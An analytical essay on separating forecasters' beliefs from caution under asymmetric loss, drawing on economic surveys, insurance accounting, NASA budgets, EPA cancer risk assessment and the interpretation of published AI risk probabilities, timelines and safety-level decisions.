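The choice of instruments can change the result even when the form of the loss is the same. Lee and Wang (2025), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, studied the average one-quarter-ahead forecasts of the same US survey, with data up to 2019. They assumed quad-quad loss and estimated a/(a + b) first with all their candidate instruments, then with only a constant and the latest change in the variable, and then with the instruments that a statistical procedure selected as valid and informative.

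| Growth rate | All instruments | Two instruments | Selected instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Prices | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Consumption | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Investment | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

None of the estimates for GDP and prices is significantly different from one-half. For consumption, all three suggest that forecasters would rather forecast too low than too high, but the implied ratio ranges from 1.7 to 3.4. For investment, the estimates range from just above one-half to well below it.

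Lee and Wang prefer the selected instruments, and their simulations support this choice. When the true value was 0.2 and they included invalid instruments, the estimate averaged 0.035 with 200 observations and 0.021 with 2,000, so more data didn't help. With the selected instruments, it averaged 0.21 and 0.20. For consumption, however, the test with the selected instruments rejects rationality at the 5% level even when asymmetry is allowed. The method assumes rationality, so it is hard to interpret the consumption estimate of 0.23 as a measure of anybody's loss.

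Their results also depend on comparing the forecasts with the most recently revised figures, which the forecasters couldn't have known. An average forecast can also hide caution, because forecasters who lean high cancel out those who lean low. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) warns that, in the European Central Bank's survey, standard ways of combining forecasts can produce artificial movements when people join, leave or skip rounds. An apparent change in caution might therefore only reflect who answered that quarter.

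Researchers sometimes compare forecasters under an asymmetric loss that the researchers chose, which is different from inferring the loss the forecasters used. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that at one horizon the Bank of England's inflation forecasts significantly beat those of surveyed professionals under a loss that penalizes overprediction more heavily. This suggests that the professionals overpredicted inflation more than the Bank did. They may still have forecast well by their own standards, since some may have had clients who were more worried about inflation turning out higher than expected.

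### Caution or pessimism?

All of these estimates assume that forecasters' beliefs are right on average. Two hydrologists might both forecast 110 cm for a river whose level has a true mean of 100 cm and a standard deviation of 20 cm. One minimizes squared error and mistakenly believes that the mean is 110 cm. The other correctly believes that the mean is 100 cm but adds 10 cm out of caution, because of a LINEX loss with a = 0.05. Both forecasts are 10 cm too high on average, so a researcher who assumes rationality will classify both hydrologists as cautious.

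Caution is easier to detect when uncertainty varies from day to day. The cautious hydrologist adds only 0.6 cm when the standard deviation is 5 cm but 40 cm when it is 40 cm, so someone who always overestimated the river's level by 10 cm would leave a different record. But a pessimist whose error grew with the variance in the same way would leave an identical record. A researcher can tell the two apart only by assuming that such a pattern of mistaken belief is implausible.

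Patton and Timmermann's reweighting of probabilities, which turned the cautious hydrologist's forecast into an ordinary mean, works for a wide range of loss functions and any number of forecasts. They prove that under the new probabilities, the forecast errors have all the usual properties of errors from optimal forecasts under squared error. Every cautious forecaster covered by the proof would therefore publish the same numbers as some possible forecaster with symmetric loss and distorted beliefs.

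The proof excludes lin-lin loss, whose slope jumps at zero error, but a similar method works there. Suppose the hydrologist reports the 90th percentile because the loss ratio is 9 to 1. If we multiply the probability of every outcome above the forecast by nine and rescale, half the probability is above the forecast and half below, so the forecast is the median of the new distribution. Somebody who believed that distribution and minimized absolute error would report the same forecast.

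Patton and Timmermann studied the median inflation forecast from the US survey for 84 quarters between 1983 and 2003. The forecasts were too high by an average of 0.35 percentage points, far more than chance could explain. The errors weren't significantly correlated over time, and their variance seemed stable. An optimal forecast would produce this pattern under any loss that depends only on the error, as long as only the mean of the predictive distribution changes. Patton and Timmermann therefore found no evidence against rationality once they allowed for a different loss.

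But forecasters who consistently expected inflation to be 0.35 points higher than it turned out would also pass this test, and that is a plausible mistake for people who had lived through the 1970s. The errors can't show whether the forecasters feared underpredicting inflation or just expected it to be too high.

A forecaster with accurate beliefs and symmetric loss can still be biased. Financial analysts tend to forecast company earnings too high, and *Are analysts' loss functions asymmetric?* describes two possible explanations: analysts face unequal rewards and penalties for errors in different directions, or they minimize absolute error and earnings are skewed. If a company has a 90% chance of earning $1 a share and a 10% chance of losing $2, the median is $1 and the mean is 70 cents. An analyst who reports the median will be 30 cents too high on average without favouring either kind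 of error. The study uses LINEX loss to separate the explanations, because a forecaster with LINEX loss appears biased even when earnings are symmetric.

Assuming rationality can also lead to the wrong answer, as it would have for the students in Schweitzer and Cachon's newsvendor experiment. The experimenters knew the real losses, but researchers studying published forecasts usually don't, which is why Elliott and colleagues ended by calling for data on the losses that forecast errors cause.

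### Asking the same person for a distribution

A better way to separate beliefs from caution is to ask forecasters for a distribution as well as a point forecast. If two hydrologists both forecast 110 cm, the pessimistic one will give a distribution centred on 110 cm and the cautious one will give a distribution centred on 100 cm. This difference is visible before the river rises, and seeing it doesn't require assuming that either hydrologist's beliefs are accurate.

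Surveys usually ask for the distribution as a histogram, so the comparison is approximate. Suppose an economist gives these probabilities for next year's growth.

| Growth | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 10% |
| 1 to 2% | 30% |
| 2 to 3% | 40% |
| 3 to 4% | 20% |

The median must be between 2 and 3%. The mean must be between 1.7% (if growth is always at the bottom of the range it falls in) and 2.7% (if it is always at the top). A point forecast of 2.5% could therefore be the median or the mean. A point forecast of 3.2% is too high to be either, and it is at or above the 80th percentile. If the economist has lin-lin loss, the loss per unit of underprediction must be at least four times the loss per unit of overprediction.

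Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, compared point forecasts of GDP growth and inflation in the US survey with the same forecasters' probability distributions. Most point forecasts were quite close to the centre of the forecaster's distribution. When they differed, the point forecast tended to be more favourable for the economy than the distribution's mean, median or mode.

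Elliott and colleagues inferred from forecast errors that US forecasters treated overpredicting growth as worse than underpredicting it. That caution should make their point forecasts lower than their own means, but Engelberg, Manski and Williams found that point forecasts tended to be higher when the two differed. The studies aren't fully comparable, because Elliott and colleagues' main results are for nominal growth and the samples differ. Still, the conflict suggests that at least some of the apparent caution was really a belief that growth would be lower than it turned out to be.

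A point forecast can also disagree with a histogram because the histogram is out of date, rather than because of the loss function. Clements (2010), in *Explanations of the inconsistencies in survey respondents' forecasts*, found that some forecasters don't update their histograms when new information arrives. Suppose an economist's histogram is three months old and has a mean of 2%, but good news has since raised the economist's expectation to 2.5%. A point forecast of 2.5% would look optimistic next to the histogram, although it is the economist's true current expectation.

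Comparing the accuracy of the two answers helps to separate these explanations. If the histogram is current and the point forecast is deliberately optimistic, the histogram's mean should predict the average outcome better. If the histogram is out of date, the point forecast should do better. Clements found that the point forecasts were more accurate, which favours outdated histograms over deliberate optimism. This result is for the survey as a whole, so a few members could still be deliberately optimistic.

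Research on this question continues. *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited* (Clements, 2025) uses an extended dataset to re-examine delayed updating, and to study how point forecasts and histograms react to news and whether people find histograms too complicated. Clements notes that earlier studies found point forecasts systematically above or below the histogram means, depending on whether the variable was inflation or GDP growth.

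Surveys could reduce the ambiguity by collecting the point forecast and the histogram at the same time and asking members to confirm that the histogram is up to date. They could also ask whether the point forecast is a mean, a median or a mode, since these can be far apart even when the forecaster has not adjusted the forecast out of caution.

Even then, comparing a forecaster's point forecast with their distribution can't detect caution that affects both. A hydrologist who moves the whole distribution up by 10 cm to be safe, and then reports its mean, will look consistent. A long record could show that the river crests below the stated median on more than half of days, but mistaken beliefs would produce the same record. When there is no record, as with forecasts of when a new technology will arrive, the comparison may be the only statistical check.

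## How do institutions publish cautious figures beside central ones?

If an institution publishes its central estimate and its cautious figure separately, nobody has to search its past forecasts for hidden caution. A central estimate is a mean, median or mode that is not adjusted for the stakes. Insurers publish both figures in their accounts, and some other institutions do so in part.

| Convention | Cautious figure | Percentile | Who sets it | Central estimate shown? |
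|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II (EU insurance) | Best estimate plus risk margin | None for the total | EU law | Yes |
| IFRS 17 (insurance accounts) | Expected value plus risk adjustment | Varies, often about the 75th | The insurer | Usually |
| NASA budgets | Cost and schedule commitment | 70% for both together | NASA | No |
| IPCC sea level | Low-likelihood, high-impact case | No firm one | The report's authors | Yes |
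| UK National Risk Register | Reasonable worst case | None | Government departments | No |
| US cancer risk | Upper-bound potency | 95% confidence limit, plus other cautious assumptions | Environmental Protection Agency | Where practicable |

### An estimate plus a margin

EU insurers must hold funds against claims that may not arrive for decades. Under Solvency II, the EU's solvency rules, they value these claims using a best estimate and a risk margin. The best estimate is the probability-weighted average of future cash flows, discounted for interest. The risk margin is the cost of holding the required capital until the last claim is paid. This capital must cover a year's losses with 99.5% probability. EU law sets the annual cost of this capital at 6%, falling to 4.75% in January 2027.

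Suppose an insurer's best estimate is €100 million, and the capital it needs over the next four years is €20 million, €15 million, €10 million and €5 million, a total of €50 million. Ignoring interest, the margin is 6% of that total, or €3 million, so the insurer holds €103 million. If the rate is 4.75% instead, the margin falls to about €2.4 million and the best estimate stays at €100 million.

The size of the margin is partly a political choice. Insurance Europe, the industry's lobby group, asked the EU to set a parameter called lambda at 92.5% with no lower limit, which would reduce the capital counted ten years ahead by 54%. Readers can follow such a change easily because it affects only the margin. However, when insurers can match a claim reliably with traded investments, they value it at the market price and don't have to separate a central estimate from a margin.

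IFRS 17, the international accounting standard for insurance contracts, took effect in 2023. Under it, an insurer starts with an unbiased expected value and adds a risk adjustment, which is the compensation it requires for bearing uncertainty. If a claim is equally likely to cost 90 or 110, the adjustment is the payment that would make the insurer as willing to take on that claim as one certain to cost 100. The insurer must keep this adjustment out of its expected value and discount rate so that it doesn't count the same caution twice.

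Each insurer chooses its own method but must disclose the confidence level that its adjustment corresponds to. The UK government's Financial Reporting Advisory Board noted in its *IFRS 17 Update* (2021) that many private insurers were likely to use 75%. Under lin-lin loss, that level is right if a pound of shortfall costs three times as much as a pound of excess.

Suppose an insurer's claims are normally distributed with a mean of £100 million and a standard deviation of £10 million. At the 75th percentile, it reports £100 million plus an adjustment of £6.7 million. A reader who assumes a normal distribution can use these figures to calculate the standard deviation, and then the 95th percentile, which is about £116 million.

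Confidence levels are harder to compare when the distributions have different shapes. An insurer with a 1% chance of paying £1 billion and a 99% chance of paying nothing has an expected cost of £10 million, but its 75th percentile cost is zero. If the insurer adds £5 million to the expected cost, its confidence level is 99%, although it holds only £15 million against a possible £1 billion. IFRS 17 avoids part of this problem by requiring larger adjustments for rare, severe risks than for frequent, mild ones.

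The EU insurance regulator's *Report on the implementation of IFRS 17* (EIOPA, 2024) described the new standard as a move from implicit prudence to an explicit adjustment. Germany's national accounting rules still use implicit prudence. According to a survey by the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), German life and health insurers choose all their assumptions cautiously, with no explicit margin and no consistent level of certainty. A reader of those accounts can't tell how much caution the figures include, just as someone who sees the hydrologist's forecast of 110 cm can't tell that the mean is 100.

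IFRS 17 also has gaps. For many contracts of a year or less, insurers can value the remaining cover from the premiums they have received, without publishing an expected value for it. The UK's accounting regulator, the FRC, found in *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts Interim Disclosures* that the quality of disclosure varied, including on the risk adjustment. The IFRS 17 adjustment can also differ from the Solvency II margin for the same business. EIOPA (2024) found that the adjustment was much lower than the margin for life insurance and slightly higher for other insurance.

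### Two budgets for one spacecraft

NASA publishes two cautious figures for a large project. According to NASA's *NAII 7120.1*, projects costing more than $250 million need an Agency Baseline Commitment, which is used to judge the agency's performance, and a Management Agreement, which binds the project's managers. Each has a joint confidence level, the probability that the project will meet both its budget and its deadline. The standard level for the commitment is 70%. An earlier directive, *NID 7120.122*, required officials to justify any lower level in writing. Funding must correspond to a joint confidence level of at least 50%.

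A joint level of 70% requires a budget at or above the 70th percentile of cost, because the project has to meet both its budget and its schedule. If cost and schedule were independent and NASA set both at the same percentile, each would have to be at the 84th, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. If they moved together perfectly, the 70th would be enough. For a project whose cost is normally distributed with a mean of $1 billion and a standard deviation of $200 million, the budget would be about $1.2 billion in the first case and $1.1 billion in the second.

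The 50% figure isn't a median either. If cost and schedule were independent, it would be at about the 71st percentile of each. Treating it as a central estimate would overstate the project's expected cost.

### Worst cases without a percentile

The IPCC's latest assessment of sea level, from 2021, gives a central estimate for very high emissions: a median rise of 0.77 metres by 2100 above the 1995–2014 average, with a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres. The IPCC added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists poorly understand how ice sheets collapse. It called this a low-likelihood, high-impact case and had low confidence in the projections behind it.

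A planner can't work out the chance of the 2-metre case from the likely range, because the high case includes processes that the IPCC couldn't quantify with enough confidence to include in the range. Fitting a normal curve to the upper half of the range would give a rise of 2 metres less than one chance in a million, which the IPCC didn't claim. Publishing the two separately shows planners that the high case rests on different science.

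The UK government's National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst case for each emergency, such as a flood or a pandemic. This is the worst plausible version of the event after officials exclude highly unlikely variations. Departments choose the scenario with the help of experts, and the register gives its likelihood in broad bands. In the 2023 edition, the pandemic scenario had up to 840,000 deaths and a 5 to 25% chance of happening within five years.

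That is useful for deciding how many hospital beds to plan for, but a reader can't calculate the expected number of deaths from it. Multiplying 840,000 by 15% gives 126,000, which leaves out all milder and more severe pandemics. The reader also can't tell how bad a typical pandemic would be, because "reasonable" has no fixed percentile.

### An upper bound for cancer risk

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still uses its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) to estimate how much a chemical raises the risk of cancer. Most data come from animals that received large doses, so assessors must extrapolate to the small doses that people receive. A common method starts with the dose that causes tumours in an extra 10% of the animals. Assessors take the lower 95% confidence limit on that dose and draw a straight line from there down to zero. A lower dose for the same harm means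 a more potent chemical, so the slope of this line is an upper bound on potency.

For example, suppose the best estimate of the 10% dose is 20 mg per kilogram of body weight per day and the lower limit is 10 mg. The upper-bound potency is 0.1/10, or 0.01 per mg, and the central one is 0.005. EPA also distinguishes central exposure, for a typical person, from high-end exposure, which is above about the 90th percentile of the population. If these are 0.001 and 0.005 mg, the estimated extra cancers per million people are:

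| | Typical person | Highly exposed person |
|---|---|---|
| Central potency | 5 | 25 |
| Upper-bound potency | 10 | 50 |

The two columns describe different people. Within each column, the two rows describe the same people with different degrees of caution. Someone who sees only the 50 can't tell how much of it comes from heavy exposure and how much from caution.

Even the top row may be cautious, because it assumes a linear model. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser reported that using the confidence limit usually multiplied a risk estimate by two or three. The linear model they described often gave estimates hundreds or thousands of times higher than rival models did. The "95%" therefore covers only the statistical error within one model, and the caution it adds may be a small part of the total. EPA's guidelines call for central estimates alongside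 the bounds where practicable, but a central estimate within a cautious model isn't necessarily central overall.

### How caution compounds

A risk estimate is often a product, such as emissions times exposure times potency. If assessors use a cautious value for each factor, the result is more cautious than any of them. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, five independent factors are each set at twice their expected value, so the estimate is 32 times the expected risk.

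Percentiles also compound when factors are multiplied. Suppose three independent factors are lognormal, and the logarithm of each has standard deviation σ. On the log scale, the 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645σ above its median, so the product of the three 95th percentiles is 3 × 1.645σ above the median of the product. But the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of only √3σ, because high values of one factor often coincide with low values of another. The product of the 95th percentiles is therefore √3 × 1.645 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.8th percentile.

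| Number of factors | Percentile of the product if each factor is at its 95th | Percentile for each factor that puts the product at its 95th |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 95th |
| 2 | 99th | 88th |
| 3 | 99.8th | 83rd |
| 5 | 99.99th | 77th |

If each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median, multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives a risk 27 times the median. The true 95th percentile of the risk is only 6.7 times the median, and the mean is about twice the median.

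Compounding is weaker when the factors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of logarithms, the product of three 95th percentiles is at the 98th percentile, and with perfect correlation it stays at the 95th.

Caution also compounds when cautious figures are added together. If NASA budgeted ten independent projects of equal size at the 70th percentile of cost, and their costs were normally distributed, the combined budget would cover the combined cost about 95% of the time.

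Critics of EPA call this problem "cascading conservatism". The best reply is Finkel (1994), *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a US National Research Council report on EPA's methods. Finkel points out that when a quantity can't be negative and is very uncertain, its mean can be as high as its 95th percentile. For a lognormal factor with a geometric standard deviation of 25, the mean is 178 times the median and the 95th percentile is 199 times the median. Multiplying the 95th percentiles of three such independent factors gives the 99.8th percentile of their product, which is only 1.4 times the product's mean.

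Both sides are right about the arithmetic, so the dispute is about how uncertain the factors are. For three independent lognormal factors of equal spread, the product of the 95th percentiles is at most 58 times the mean of the product. It reaches that maximum when one standard deviation multiplies or divides a factor by about 5.

Finkel's reply works best for extremely uncertain factors, but in those cases a lognormal distribution can imply impossible risks. If the median risk were one in a million, three factors, each with a spread of 25, would imply a mean risk of 5.6, and no probability can exceed 1. Assessors would have to cut off the upper tail, which would lower the mean and make the compounded figure look more exaggerated again.

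### Does caution distort priorities?

Nichols and Zeckhauser objected mainly that the degree of exaggeration varies. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate the risk from A by a factor of 2 and the risk from B by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the chemicals are substitutes, a regulator who bans B will push people towards A, the more dangerous one.

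Uniform rules don't prevent this. The EPA used results from the most sensitive species and sex of animal tested, so a chemical looked more dangerous the more it was tested. If four equally relevant tests each have a typical error of a factor of 3, the highest result will usually be about three times the true value. With only one test, the typical result has no such bias.

Lead in petrol is a real example. In 1985 EPA estimated that a sharp cut in lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year among white men aged 40 to 59. It left out everyone else because the best data were for that group. Opponents argued that less lead would mean more benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated the benzene risk much more cautiously, by extrapolating to the whole population from workers with exposures more than 1,000 times higher.

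Comparing the two figures was misleading but did no harm. Even the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations was under four cancers a year, and EPA went ahead with the cut. The example shows that unequal caution can mislead, but it is weaker evidence of how often this leads to bad decisions. Nichols and Zeckhauser also cite a review that found cancer regulations tended to cost much more per life saved than safety regulations. Differences in caution may explain part of that gap, but so could a public preference for preventing cancer.

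They accept that people may fear death from cancer more than other deaths, but argue that this should affect the value placed on preventing a case, not the estimated number of cases. Similarly, a city that cares most about poor readers should give their progress more weight when choosing a reading programme, without overstating how well the programme works.

An upper bound can also lead a cautious person to the riskier choice. Suppose one chemical has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing cancer. Another has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The second has the higher upper bound, but its overall chance of causing cancer is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first. Risk aversion doesn't change which chemical is better for an individual, because both have the same two possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer.

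Nichols and Zeckhauser therefore want scientists to report the range of estimates with a probability for each, and policy makers to use the mean. If a risk has a 90% chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 10,000, the mean is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the upper bound and nearly double the most likely value.

### The defence of conservative defaults

Finkel wrote for the members of the committee who wanted EPA to keep choosing cautious assumptions. Under their approach, where scientists consider several models plausible, EPA would use the one that gives the highest risk estimate. It would replace that model only when scientists broadly agreed that another one was now at the cautious end of the plausible range.

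The argument is partly about asymmetric loss. An industry group had compared EPA's estimates to an inflated forecast of the taxi ride to Dulles Airport. Finkel answered that a traveller wants a cautious number for that trip.

Finkel also argued that no single number is neutral, because the mode, median and mean each imply a different weighting of errors. A "best estimate" is often a mode or median, which is usually below the mean when the risk is skewed. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, the most likely value is about half the mean. Both sides reject the most likely value as a basis for policy, so they are closer than they seem.

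Finkel objects on practical grounds that a manager who receives only a central estimate doesn't know how much caution to add. A standard safety factor would be too large for some chemicals and too small for others, just as the hydrologist's fixed margin is too large on calm days and too small on turbulent ones. The assessor has to study the cautious end of the range anyway, because the mean depends on it. Finkel also distinguishes the level of conservatism, which is the percentile, from its amount, which is the distance from the central estimate. If EPA holds the level constant, the amount shrinks as research reduces the uncertainty.

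These are good reasons to calculate a cautious figure, but they don't justify publishing it alone. The opposing appendix, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, accepts cautious assumptions as a starting point but argues that Finkel's test for replacing them is so strict that it would discourage research. With the default assumptions, the upper bound on the cancer risk from formaldehyde at 1 part per million was 1.6%. Measurements of how much of the chemical reached the tissue lowered it to 0.28% using data from rats, and then to 0.033% using data from monkeys. If EPA had kept the default while scientists still considered it plausible, it would have used a figure almost 50 times as high.

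According to the appendix, if assessors publish one cautious number, whoever chose the assumptions has also in effect chosen the policy. This is the inductive-risk problem in an official setting. The appendix's preferred alternative is to tell the traveller that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, that there is a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes, and that the chance of the trip taking more than an hour is below 5%.

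Finkel replied that he too wanted EPA to publish distributions, and that managers could still decide not to act on a high estimate. The two appendices therefore mostly agree on publication, but they differ on what to do when one model implies a high risk and another implies none. Finkel would keep the cautious model until scientists reached a consensus, while the opposing appendix recommends reporting both results and, where possible, the probability of each. The second approach seems better for a published estimate, because a manager can still act on the high figure but can also see how likely it is to be wrong. Finkel's approach is easier to defend for a first screening, where the aim is to avoid dismissing a dangerous chemical.

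### Recovering the central estimate

Unless an institution publishes its central estimate, readers need to know both the percentile of a cautious figure and the spread of the distribution to undo the caution. Suppose an agency reports a risk of 10 in a million and says that this is the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution. The median is 3.2 in a million if one standard deviation is a factor of 2, but 0.23 in a million if it is a factor of 10.

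Solvency II and IFRS 17 meet this standard for most contracts, because the insurer calculates the expected value first and reports the margin separately. The IPCC meets it for sea level by giving a median, although nobody can attach a reliable probability to its 2-metre case. A reader can infer something about the spread of costs from NASA's two figures, but would also need to know how closely cost and schedule move together. For EPA's cancer estimates, a reader can recover the central value within a model if EPA publishes it, but can't recover an average across models unless someone assigns each model a probability. The UK's reasonable worst case has no central estimate, so it is safest to treat it as a planning scenario rather than a forecast.

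## Are published AI risk figures probabilities or decisions?

Insurers have to publish the expected value of a claim separately from the margin they add for caution. No rule requires this for figures about AI, and similar-looking figures can mean different things. "10 to 20%" may be a person's credence or a summary of other people's opinions. "2027" may be a mode, a median or a date to plan for. "Safety Level 3" is a set of safeguards that a company has decided to use. The people who publish these figures usually explain what they mean, but sometimes only in a later correction.

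### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on AI, gave one of the best-known personal probabilities. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reports that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%. In a video from the same year, Hinton said he actually thinks the risk is above 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He called 10 to 20% a plausible figure that takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows.

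Hinton therefore adjusts his number before publishing it, but he attributes this to other people's views, not to the stakes. The adjustment also lowers the number, whereas someone who exaggerated for fear of missing a catastrophe would raise it. Ordinary deference is enough to explain the adjustment. Averaging the log odds of his own 50% and a colleague's 3%, with equal weight, would give 15%, though he hasn't described such a calculation.

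It is less clear which number is his credence. If other people's views have changed his mind, his credence is 10 to 20%, and 50% is what he would believe without them. If he would still bet at 50%, the 10 to 20% figure describes opinion among his colleagues. The two numbers may also describe different events, because the newspaper's figure is for extinction within thirty years and the one in the video is for "the existential threat", with no deadline.

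The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had to correct a figure for a similar reason. According to a discussion of FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report on an expert panel first presented a result about "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as a probability. The institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description, and the average answer was 23%. A panelist who was certain that progress wouldn't be rapid could still have answered 23% if they expected some colleagues to disagree.

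### Modes, medians and planning dates

Dates are easier to misread than probabilities because a single year is rarely published with a statement of what it represents. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its five writers said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, not making a recommendation. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

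The mode and the median can be years apart when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. For example, a forecaster in April 2025 might have a lognormal distribution for the time until some AI milestone, with a median of five years and a standard deviation of 0.8 for the natural logarithm of that time.

| Summary | Waiting time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.8 years | Early 2027 |
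| Mode | 2.6 years | Late 2027 |
| Median | 5 years | Spring 2030 |
| Mean | 6.9 years | Early 2032 |

This forecaster thinks there is only a 21% chance of reaching the milestone by the modal date. A government that loses nine times as much for each year its forecast is too late as for each year it is too early should plan for the 10th percentile. The mode and the planning date are both in 2027, although the forecaster thinks the milestone is more likely than not to come after 2029.

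Eli Lifland, one of the five who wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, so the timeline no longer matched it.

Newspapers later reported that the AI Futures Project had postponed its prediction. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several articles had compared the old mode with a new median or with a model's output. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from the 2027 mode makes the delay look a year longer.

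Some of the articles used a third kind of date, which the model produces when every parameter is set to its median. That date can differ from the median date. Suppose a project has two independent steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking six. The median for each step is one year, so the median parameters give a total of two years. But the project has only a 36% chance of finishing in two years, and its median duration is seven years.

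The group has since moved its dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team if it could have only one, would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The most important evidence for these forecasts was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

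They call for a pause in the same post, but separately from the forecast. The forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and readers need to keep that condition in mind. If a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 35%. The condition also means the forecasters don't have to guess whether governments will take their advice.

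People who want a pause have a motive to publish early dates. This group moved its dates back by years in 2025 while still urging people to prepare. That is weak evidence that the dates are its real estimates, because someone who always published a cautious 10th percentile would also have moved it back as the evidence changed.

Anthropic has described when powerful AI might arrive in two ways that can imply different probabilities. By powerful AI it meant, among other things, AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. When Anthropic announced its recommendations to the White House in March 2025, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could emerge as soon as"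 would be a fair description of a 10th percentile.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, noted the same ambiguity in several of the company's statements and adopted about 50% as a working interpretation. The author's own estimate was about 6%, made a year before METR's estimate of faster progress, and it now looks low beside the November forecasts. But the author kept the probability separate from the stakes, calling powerful AI by early 2027 very unlikely while adding that 6% was high enough to be very concerning.

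### Safety levels are decisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches the capability thresholds it sets. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which adds protection against theft of the model and against its use in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed these protections.

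Anthropic didn't have to determine that the model had crossed the threshold. Its policy also requires the higher level when the company has not established that a model is far enough below the threshold, and it allows the company to err on the side of caution. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3. The new model did better in testing, and the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Anthropic later called the change "a precautionary decision".

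Under the cost-loss rule, this reveals little about the probability. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cause a loss of 1, through extra computing and refusals of legitimate questions, and going without necessary ones causes a loss of 100. A company should then activate safeguards whenever the chance that they are necessary is above about 1%. One company might put that chance at 2% and another at 90%, and both would announce ASL-3. Outsiders don't know the losses, and even if they did, they would learn only that the company's estimate was above about 1%.

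Anthropic also had reasons to act at a lower probability than this rule implies. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had already begun preparing the safeguards for future models, so it had spent part of the cost. Using them early would let it test and improve them before it needed them. If that benefit were worth half of the remaining cost, the probability threshold for acting would fall from 1% to 0.5%. The company could also remove the safeguards later if it concluded that the model was below the capability threshold.

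OpenAI made a comparable decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability under its safety framework and activated the matching safeguards. It stated in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking a precautionary approach.

A third case is closer to a forecast. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up, and Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models. Readers can infer something about the company's beliefs from this, but not how probable a speed-up has to be before Anthropic counts it as expected. METR's figure for the same company is an ordinary estimate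 with a range. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

### A loss ratio of eight, or a disagreement

Personal probabilities could still contain hidden caution. The best data for examining this come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The next table gives median probabilities for events by 2100, most of them from FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it. For nuclear war and AI, the expert figures come from specialists in that risk.

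| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.3 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |

The odds formula multiplies a forecaster's odds by the ratio of the two losses. If the AI experts privately agreed with the superforecasters' 0.38% but weighted a missed extinction 8.1 times as heavily as a false alarm, they would report 3%, and that ratio is not extreme when the event is human extinction.

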